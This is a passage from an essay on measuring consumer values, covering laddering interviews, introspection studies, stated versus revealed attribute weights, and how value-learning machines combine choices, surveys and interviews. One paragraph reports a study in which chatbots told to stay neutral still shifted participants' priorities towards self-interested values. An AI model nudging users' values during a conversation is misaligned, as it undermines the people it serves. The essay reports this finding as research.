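*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves making it. How much this objection matters for laddering depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Someone forecasting sales needs to know the causes, including shelf position, but a researcher studying what a buyer considers worth having can still learn from reasons that didn't cause the purchase.

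Giving reasons can also change the preference itself. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams. Those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Analysing reasons again moved their choices away from expert opinion, and so did evaluating every attribute of every course. Rating every attribute resembles the direct ratings that market researchers use, so laddering may not be the only method that affects what it measures.

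Preferring a jam that experts dislike isn't a mistake, though. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept this point in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and judge choices by a better test, whether people are happy with them later. They showed 43 women at an American university five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and took one home.

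Twenty of the 21 women who hadn't analysed their reasons chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About three weeks later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters. The satisfaction score combined how much they liked the poster, how much money they would want for it, and whether they still had it, had hung it up and planned to keep it.

Wilson and colleagues think the appeal of the humorous posters was easier to put into words. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking them as for disliking them, and their ratings closely followed those reasons. After a few weeks, they probably stopped thinking about the reasons and went back to their usual taste. This explanation is incomplete, because even among the women who chose a painting, those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied on average. Perhaps some of them chose the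 wrong painting, but the study is too small to tell.

An invented explanation would affect comparisons with choices differently from a changed preference. If a woman invents a reason for buying chips but her taste stays the same, her ladder may not match what she buys, either today or next month. If the interview temporarily changes her taste, her ladder will match a choice she makes immediately afterwards but not her later purchases. The Dutch students who explained their considerations and then planned a shopping trip could have shown this temporary agreement.

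Values at the top of the ladder may be especially vulnerable. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, propose that values are beliefs that most people share and rarely question, so people have few arguments ready to support them. In their experiments, analysing the reasons for a value changed how people rated it, but only when the researchers hadn't supplied supporting reasons. This suggests the change came from a lack of arguments and not just from thinking about the value.

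A respondent who has just explained why equality matters might therefore rate it differently in a survey. The new rating isn't necessarily worse. Maio and Olson found that ratings made after analysing reasons predicted related attitudes less well than earlier ratings did, but only among high self-monitors, who tend to adjust how they present themselves to suit the people around them.

Reflection can also strengthen the link between a value and behaviour. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001), people who thought about their reasons for valuing equality then treated arbitrary groups more equally than people whom the researchers had only reminded of equality. Thinking about reasons for helpfulness also made people more helpful than rating their positive feelings about it did. In *The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and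 Olson, 2003), people who had built a defence of equality were less persuaded by a later message against it.

These results show that giving reasons for a value can make it more influential and harder to change. That doesn't necessarily make it a better value, since people could just as easily build a one-sided case for a poor priority. Researchers would have to follow people for longer to tell whether giving reasons improves their values or temporarily distorts them.

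Researchers could give a random half of a sample a laddering interview and the other half an unrelated interview, then have everyone fill in a value survey and choose a product to keep. A month later, everyone would repeat the survey and rate their satisfaction with the product. If laddering had temporarily distorted people's judgment, the two groups' survey answers would differ at first and then converge, and the laddering group would be less satisfied with their products. If it had improved their judgment, the difference in survey answers should last, and the laddering group should be more satisfied. A lasting difference with no gain in satisfaction would be harder to interpret, because people can also hold on to bad reasons.

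### How well people know their own weights

Even a person with stable preferences may not know how much weight she gives each attribute. She might say that price and flavour matter equally when her choices depend almost entirely on flavour. If this is common, the weights people report should differ from those inferred from their choices, even when both concern the same options and contain little random error.

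Recent evidence suggests that people know much more about how they weigh attributes when making choices than decision scientists had predicted. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make choices and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights that best fit their choices ranged from .57 to .86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as would be expected by chance.

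These are correlations within each person, so they could be high partly because nearly everyone has similar priorities. But Morris and colleagues also found that people described their own decisions more accurately than informed observers did. An observer can guess that most people care about price, so the difference suggests that people know something about their own choices beyond what is typical of most people.

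The weights people report can correlate highly with the weights implied by their choices and still be far off. Suppose a woman's choices show that she gives flavour, price and packaging 60%, 30% and 10% of the total weight, but she reports 40%, 32.5% and 27.5%. The two sets of weights correlate perfectly, because each reported figure is 25 points plus a quarter of the real one. Yet she greatly underestimates the weight she gives flavour, and a forecast based on her report could easily be wrong about which product she will choose.

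The doctors' nearly equal ratings might be an error of this kind. They might also be accurate answers to a different question, if the doctors took "important" to mean something a good prescription must have. A researcher could test this by asking doctors, right after they chose, how much each attribute had affected their choices. If they gave most of the weight to the safety of the fetus, the original disagreement would have come from the wording of the question, but if their answers were still nearly equal, they would be misjudging what affected their choices.

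Differences in what people were asked seem to explain at least some of the disagreement in the older studies. Those studies compared conjoint analysis with general ratings of importance, whereas Morris and colleagues asked people about specific choices they had made and got mostly higher correlations. This comparison is rough because the products, samples and calculations differed, but it suggests that a low correlation between general ratings and choices is weak evidence that people don't know what matters to them.

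### Decisions people haven't made before

Some people may not have settled how much each attribute of a product matters to them. Martin and Winteregg argue that people learn this by buying the product several times and experiencing the results. Until then, they are unsure, and their answers depend on the task, because a rating task directs their attention to one attribute at a time, whereas a conjoint task makes them trade attributes off. Once they have bought the product often enough, the task should have little effect on their answers.

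On this view, familiarity with the product isn't enough. A student who has ridden in cars all her life may never have had to decide whether a bigger boot is worth another $1,000.

The hypothesis predicts close agreement for things people often buy and poor agreement for things they rarely buy. Martin and Winteregg support it by contrasting two studies of students' judgments. Six methods agreed poorly about cars in the first study, while two methods agreed very closely about spring break destinations in the second. But the studies used different measures, and one compared whole options while the other compared attributes. The first study also found poor agreement for birth control, a result Martin and Winteregg leave out of their explanation. Some of the students had probably chosen birth control before, so this result doesn't clearly fit the hypothesis.

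Groceries are a harder case. Most people have bought eggs dozens of times, but when Bilovich asked about eggs in two different ways, free-range ranked first in one set of answers and price ranked first in the other. These rankings are averages over many people, so a few uncertain respondents might have changed the order. People may also learn little from repeated purchases if they buy out of habit and barely notice the results, and someone who has always bought free-range eggs has never found out whether she would miss them.

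*The Effect of Primed Reference Points on the Shape of Attribute-Value Functions*, by van Ittersum and Pennings, provides better evidence that unsettled preferences are easier to influence. They changed the reference points people used to judge an attribute. Someone thinking of a ten-hour battery may see an eight-hour one as a loss, while someone thinking of a six-hour battery sees it as a gain. Since losses tend to weigh more than equal gains, battery life could matter more to the first person. The reference points changed the importance of attributes only for people who didn't already have a clear idea of how much each level was worth to them.

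This supports Martin and Winteregg's claim that unsettled preferences depend on the task, but not their claim that buying something settles them. People can also form clear preferences by reading reviews or talking to friends. Among the women who chose posters, giving reasons seemed to have less effect on those who had taken more art courses, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

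Martin and Winteregg call for studies that follow people as they gain experience. A researcher could have people complete the same direct ratings and conjoint task before they buy their first car and again after they have owned two or three. The two methods should agree more for each person the second time. Comparing experienced buyers with beginners would be quicker, but people who buy many cars may have had stronger opinions about them from the start.

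### Which disagreements better measurement would remove

Asking more questions and averaging the answers reduces random error, but it doesn't make two methods agree if they measure different things or if both produce consistent answers for different reasons. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Would reducing random error make the methods agree? | What should make them agree more |
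|---|---|---|
| The methods measure salience, relevance or determinance | No | Asking about the same dimension in every method |
| A value's importance depends on the situation | No | Describing the same situation in both methods, or averaging over many situations |
| People invent plausible reasons | No | Testing the reasons by changing the attribute and watching what people do |
| Giving reasons changes a preference for a while | No | Measuring choices and survey answers before the interview, or waiting several weeks |
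| People misjudge their own weights | Only the part due to careless answers | Asking about specific recent choices |
| People have no settled preferences | Only if their answers vary at random | Giving them experience of the decision and its results |

Repeating a method can't show whether its answers are true. If a woman believes she buys strong-tasting chips to avoid getting fat, she may say so in every interview for ten years, even if she really buys them because they are at eye level. Her ladders would be almost perfectly reliable. Unsettled preferences can also look reliable, because the same task may push a person towards the same answer each time.

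Suppose relevance and determinance correlate at .5 across people. A researcher who measures them with reliabilities of .5 and .7 should expect to observe a correlation of about .30. Better questionnaires could raise it towards .5 but not beyond it.

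## What a machine that learns values can take from each signal

A machine that estimates what people value can often predict someone's next choice from earlier ones alone. The reasons behind the choices matter more when a shop changes what it sells, as in the loyalty-card example, or when the person learns something new about the options.

Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between chips in an ordinary bag and the same chips in a compostable one, and that the only value involved is their concern for nature. We can describe how strongly the compostable bag attracts each of them with a simple model:

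pull of an attribute = believed link to a value × weight of the value

Ann is fairly sure that compostable bags help nature, but she cares about nature only moderately. Ben has doubts about the bags but cares about nature twice as much as Ann does.

| | Believed link | Weight of nature | Pull now | Pull if both believe the link is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

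If we treat the pull as a difference in utility and use the logit model, Ann and Ben each pick the compostable bag about 60 times in 100 when the prices are the same. A learner could not tell them apart even after watching thousands of these choices. Then both read a convincing article that puts the link at 0.8. Ann already believed this, so her choices stay the same, but Ben now picks the compostable bag about 69 times in 100.

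To predict this, the learner needs another source of information. Ladders provide evidence about links, and value surveys provide evidence about weights.

Neither source separates the two perfectly. In Dellaert and colleagues' model, people tend to mention a reason when its importance multiplied by its effect is large. If so, Ann and Ben are equally likely to mention nature in an interview. Their ladders would show which value the bag serves, but an interviewer would have to ask how much they think the bags help. In a survey, a 7 from Ben and a 5 from Ann wouldn't show that he cares 1.4 times as much, even after correcting for people who give high ratings in general.

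### Combining noisy signals

A learner can combine several signals even if none of them is very reliable. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many of the things people do around a robot as choices from a set of options, some of them unstated. Someone who switches the robot off could have let it carry on, so whatever it was about to do was probably worse than stopping. Someone who tells it not to go into the water could have told it to stay still, so staying still probably isn't what they want, even though it would obey the instruction. We can treat a survey answer the same way, as a choice among the points on the scale.

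Jeon and colleagues assume that people tend to pick better options but sometimes slip:

probability of picking an option = e^(β × reward of that option) ÷ sum of e^(β × reward) over all the options

The reward is how good an option is for the person, so it plays the same role as utility in conjoint analysis. β is the rationality coefficient. When β is 0, people pick at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably they pick the best option. When β is 1, the model is the same as the logit model from the chips example.

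Each kind of signal gets its own β and its own set of options. To combine signals, the learner works out how likely each signal would be if the person had a given set of values, then multiplies these probabilities. The invented example below starts with a new customer who is equally likely to resemble Ann or Ben.

| What the customer does | Probability if like Ann | Probability if like Ben | Odds that the customer is like Ben |
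|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the compostable bag | 60% | 60% | 1 to 1 |
| Rates nature as very important | 40% | 80% | 2 to 1 |
| Says the bags probably don't help much | 20% | 70% | 7 to 1 |

The choice adds nothing, but the two answers together make the learner about 88% sure that the customer is like Ben.

Multiplying is correct only if the signals are independent once we know the person's values. Suppose the customer also says in an interview that he cares about nature, and someone like Ben seems twice as likely to say this too. Multiplying would raise the odds to 14 to 1. But if he exaggerated in both the survey and the interview because he wanted to look green, the interview adds no information and the odds should not change.

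The learner can also overestimate how carefully people choose. Suppose a customer prefers either flavoured or plain chips by one unit of utility, the learner starts with even odds on each, and the customer picks plain. If the true β is 1, the odds that the customer prefers plain are about 2.7 to 1, but a learner that assumes a β of 3 would put them at about 20 to 1. People who prefer flavoured chips would pick plain 27% of the time, and each time the learner would assign a 95% probability to the wrong preference.

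*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports simulations and a user study on this problem. Overestimating people's rationality could make the learner's inferences much less accurate. Estimating β from real data for each kind of feedback worked better than assuming a standard value, even when people systematically deviated from the formula.

A better β doesn't remove a bias. If shoppers tend to buy whatever is at eye level, a low β makes the learner slower to conclude that they like those products best, but it will still reach that conclusion after enough purchases. To avoid this mistake, the learner has to include shelf position in its model. It can also be wrong about which options a shopper had. If it doesn't know that the flavoured chips have sold out, a shopper who buys plain ones will seem to prefer them. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with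 a wrong model of people could end up with a worse reward function than one a designer writes by hand.

They also simulated a robot that could choose which kind of evidence to ask for next. Complete demonstrations of a task were most useful at first, and comparisons between two routes became more useful later, for fine-tuning. Interviews and choices might complement each other similarly if interviews identify the attributes that matter and choices measure the trade-offs between them. This is only an analogy, and the simulated people never made mistakes.

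### When reasons and choices conflict

Sometimes a learner knows both what a person chose and the reason they gave, and the two suggest different values. In that case, *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives priority to the stated reason. It follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. So if people choose by weighing their values, those values should appear in their explanations.

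Liscio and colleagues applied this rule to a 2020 survey on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. In the survey, 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policies, such as having the municipality take the lead or leaving things to the market, and 876 of them wrote a total of 3,229 explanations for their allocations. Annotators had labelled the values in these explanations, and the researchers used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

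To get from points to values, they made a table linking policies to values. A policy is linked to a value if at least 20 explanations in the whole sample connected the two. Each value then gets all the points a person gave to the policies linked to it. This is a rough version of the link-times-weight model in reverse, in which every link is either 0 or 1 and everyone starts with the same links.

In one of the paper's worked examples, a resident divides 100 points among policies, which gives cost-effectiveness a score of 100, cooperation 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30. The resident gave 30 of the points to leaving things to the market, a policy linked to cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation. Suppose the resident's only explanation is that this policy would encourage cooperation. The rule then removes this resident's link between the policy and any value that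 scores higher than cooperation but is missing from the explanation. Cost-effectiveness therefore drops from 100 to 70, and cooperation ranks first.

The researchers combined this rule with two others, one for conflicts between a person's reasons for different policies and one for breaking ties. To test the results, two evaluators read residents' points and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each resident. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the scores based on points alone. Counting how often a resident mentioned each value did almost as well.

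This is weaker support for trusting reasons than it seems. Cost-effectiveness is linked to all six policies, so it gets all 100 points and ranks first or joint first for everyone, whatever they choose. Almost any method that uses information about the individual should do better than that. The researchers also drew the comparisons from cases where their methods disagreed, and the evaluators had read the explanations, which favours methods that use them. Even so, the evaluators agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both made, when about 27% would be expected by chance.

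The rule also treats silence as evidence, so if a resident doesn't mention cost because it seems too obvious, the rule would discard a link that did influence the choice.

A learner could avoid some of these mistakes by asking people what they meant. Liscio and colleagues later extended their 2022 study with a way of deciding whom to ask first. A language model labels the values in people's explanations, and a program picks the people whose points produce a ranking most different from the one their explanations produce. These people would then check whether the model had understood them.

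In the test, the program looked up the annotators' labels instead of asking any residents. Picking people whose writing and points seemed to conflict improved the estimates no faster than picking people at random. One likely reason is that the program tended to pick people who had written very little. Someone who mentions one value once leaves the other four tied, and a ranking full of ties looks very different from one based on points. So the program often picked people whose answers were incomplete rather than conflicting. It might do better if it picked only people who had named a value that their points ranked near the bottom.

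*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes experiments in which 450 participants judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. In one condition, a model states its three main inferences about a participant in ordinary language, and the participant keeps or removes each one. This lets people correct mistakes that the model could never find in their choices. But people may also accept a conclusion because it sounds plausible, as one man started to do in Yun and colleagues' study of chatbot conversations.

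### Open questions, examples and statements

In machine learning, people often show their preferences by labelling examples, such as by saying whether they would read each of 20 articles. A label can be as ambiguous as a purchase. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) point out that someone who enjoys tennis articles might follow the professional game or want to improve their own serve. An open question can reveal the reason straight away, much as asking "why" does in laddering.

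Li and colleagues tested several ways of learning people's preferences, with 388 participants and GPT-4, then one of the most capable language models. Participants had five minutes to express their preferences about articles to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. In some groups, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for people to judge. Other participants described their preferences in writing without help. For articles only, two further groups labelled examples from an existing collection. GPT-4 then estimated how each person would answer new cases.

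For articles, open questions led to significantly better predictions than labelled examples. GPT-4's questions and made-up cases did better than unaided descriptions in only six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on the measure. Each method had 20 to 30 participants per topic, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

For email addresses, the made-up cases were the only method that clearly improved on knowing nothing about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. They probably hadn't thought of universities when they wrote the rule. Open questions may work well when people already know what they like, while concrete cases are better at revealing exceptions they haven't considered.

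In a more recent experiment, reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI system predicted people's later choices better, on average, from their earlier choices than from a statement of their preferences. Their choices in two well-chosen questions could be enough for the system to predict as well as it did from the statements.

The two results don't necessarily contradict each other. Li and colleagues' participants also did worse in many cases when they had to describe their preferences unaided, so the problem may be unaided statements rather than words in general. The amount to learn may matter too. Someone's taste in articles covers hundreds of topics, and five minutes of labelling touches only a few. But if one or two tendencies, such as a dislike of risk, explain most of a person's choices, two good questions can reveal a lot.

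*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) shows another way a learner can go wrong with stated priorities. It uses a public dataset in which 1,396 people reported how much seven attributes of a chatbot's answers mattered to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. People who gave an attribute high priority preferred answers from models that others saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on measurable text features meant to represent it.

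The link-times-weight model may explain why. Suppose someone says clarity is important to them, and the learner measures clarity by sentence length. The person may have reported the weight correctly, but the learner is guessing that short sentences are clear to them, and they may find short sentences choppy. Asking why they liked a particular answer might correct the guess, but more surveys about how much people value clarity wouldn't. Even asking for reasons has limits, since Chen found that the reasons people gave for their choices also reflected how they perceived the answers more than the measured features.

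In Chen's data, information about individuals improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's preferences together. A machine may therefore predict choices quite well in some areas with almost no information about the particular person.

### Simulating people from interviews and surveys

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest direct comparison of interviews and surveys as sources for a machine. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. They also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and filled in a personality questionnaire. They played five economic games for real money, such as deciding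 how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and asked it to answer the questions as that person would.

In the 2024 version of the paper, interviews seemed clearly better than surveys. Simulations based on interviews predicted participants' General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants' own repeated answers did. Simulations based on the other questionnaires and games reached 76% when tested on 100 of the participants.

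A 2026 revision used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the difference disappeared. The table shows the new results, with errors in the games measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | About 61% | .27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | .28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | .29 |
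| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | .29 |
| The average participant's choice | – | .28 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | .21 |

The newer model may have made better use of the survey answers, but the comparison had also changed. In 2024, the researchers removed every answer in the same category as the question they were predicting, while in the revision they removed only the answers to the questions they were predicting. Someone's opinion on one kind of government spending is probably a good predictor of their opinion on another, so the change would have helped the survey-based simulations.

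Interviews and surveys also contained partly different information. Interviews predicted people's background, work, religion and well-being better, while surveys predicted their attitudes better. Using both closed about a third of the gap between the accuracy of the interview-based simulations and people's own consistency.

The interviews could probably have been much shorter. Removing a random 80% of each transcript, which leaves the equivalent of 24 minutes, lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The shortened transcripts kept most of their advantage over basic facts about a person. But a short laddering interview about chips would cover far less than 24 minutes on someone's whole life, so it might not help nearly as much.

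None of this improved the predictions for the paid games. Every simulation was about as far off as always guessing the average choice. The language model may be part of the problem, because the simulated people came closer to maximising their own earnings than the real ones did. But when the researchers trained a different model on participants' actual responses, interviews and surveys reduced its error only from .25 to .24. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

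The results therefore mostly show that what people say helps a machine predict other things they say. The General Social Survey also isn't a value survey, so the study doesn't show how well either source would reveal someone's priorities among values such as security and self-respect.

### Values drawn from conversations

Some researchers want a machine to follow people's values, not just predict their answers. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open is only a practical requirement, but intimacy is part of what the person cares about in the friendship.

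GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about how a chatbot should respond to one of three difficult requests. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice. If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admired. It then checked that the answers weren't merely instrumental, which is similar to how a laddering interviewer decides when to stop.

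GPT-4 wrote the result as a "values card" rather than a single word such as "freedom". The card listed what the participant would pay attention to, such as whether the girl could find more experienced people in her life to talk to. This is closer to a whole ladder than to its top, because it connects a value to things a chatbot can do. A learner would also get more information about such links from a card than from a survey rating.

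About 97% of participants ended up with a card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. People whose first answers were more ideological felt no less well represented than others, which suggests GPT-4 didn't replace slogans with values the participants rejected. But people may accept a flattering description of themselves, and the researchers didn't check whether the cards matched participants' survey answers or choices.

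Participants also saw cards that other people had written with GPT-4, and picked the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their own request. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for that request and 38.3% of the cards written for the other two requests. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. The similar rates could also mean that the cards are so agreeable that they sound wise almost anywhere, which would make them less useful for deciding between two responses.

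Participants read stories about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. Their answers were used to combine the cards into a "moral graph" of 85 values with 100 links between them. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may have come from how the stories were written. A fairer test would also tell each story in the opposite direction.

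The follow-up, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), argues for using such detailed descriptions, which it calls thick models of value, in institutions as well as AI systems. One of its arguments is that simpler methods can collect blanket statements such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice", which reveal little about what a person would pay attention to in a particular case.

### Should the machine trust choices or considered answers?

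The main argument for using choices is that people don't need to understand their preferences to reveal them. The participant who accepted a .edu address had a preference that their own rule misrepresented. Choices can also be quick to collect, as the two-question experiment shows, and people give something up when they make real ones. Interviews and surveys helped predict what Park and colleagues' participants said but not how they shared their money.

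One reply is that these tests favour choices because they only test predictions of similar choices. Ann and Ben's past purchases predict their future purchases well until they learn something new about the bags.

Another reply is that choices can't reveal values without an assumption about how good people are at getting what they want. Liscio and colleagues cite a 2018 argument for this by Mindermann and Armstrong. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, for example, the probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the reward, so they stay the same if we reverse the sign of both. A man who buys strong chips every week may love them, or he may hate them and reliably fail to buy what he likes. His purchases fit both explanations, and we reject the second only because it is absurd.

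Less extreme cases are harder to dismiss. A smoker's purchases could come from someone who enjoys smoking and wants to continue, or from someone who wants to stop and keeps failing. Asking the smoker would help tell which. Looking at more choices can also help where they exist, such as whether the smoker has bought nicotine patches. But the learner still has to decide whether the cigarettes or the patches show what the smoker really wants.

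One argument for considered answers is that they separate ends from means, so the learner can apply them to situations the person has never faced. People can also correct a stated value, but they may never see a value inferred from their behaviour. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI, distinguishes methods that need a user's deliberate input from those that don't, such as inferring preferences from someone's full chat history. It asked participants whether each method would be useful, whether it would leave them in control, and whether they would be comfortable with it. A method could predict well and still do badly on control and comfort.

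A conversation can change the answers it is meant to collect, as giving reasons sometimes does. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants spent up to ten minutes talking with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about a decision between their own advancement and a commitment to someone close to them. Although the models were instructed not to argue for any value or recommend an action, participants' priorities shifted for a while towards values that serve personal interests, such as achievement and independence, and away from those concerned with other people.

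Li and colleagues found no such shift. But they compared the average answers of people who had talked with GPT-4 with those of people who had written a description, so they could have missed a change that both tasks caused, or individual changes that cancelled out. Judging articles and email addresses is also less likely to affect someone's priorities than thinking through a personal dilemma.

A temporary shift is a particular problem for a learner that asks once and then acts on the answer for months. The learner could ask again a few weeks later, without another long conversation first, and give less weight to answers that have changed.

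None of these experiments appears to have tested the situation that separates Ann from Ben. A researcher could test it by measuring people's believed links and weights, recording some of their choices, and then giving everyone the same new evidence about an attribute. If the link-times-weight model is useful, it should be better than past choices alone at predicting who will choose differently. With the numbers in the example, the researcher would need to record about 430 choices by people like Ann, and as many by people like Ben, after the new evidence to have a good chance of detecting the difference between them.

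The right signal also depends on the machine's job. A shop that only wants to know how many compostable bags to order can rely mainly on past sales. A shopping assistant that acts for Ben may have information he lacks, such as that the bags don't break down where he lives and so do nothing to protect nature. An assistant that copies his past purchases will keep buying them, while one that has recorded protecting nature as his reason can tell him the bags don't help, or look for something that does. But if he buys them because he likes how they look, and only mentioned nature because an interviewer kept asking why, the second assistant may stop buying something he enjoys.
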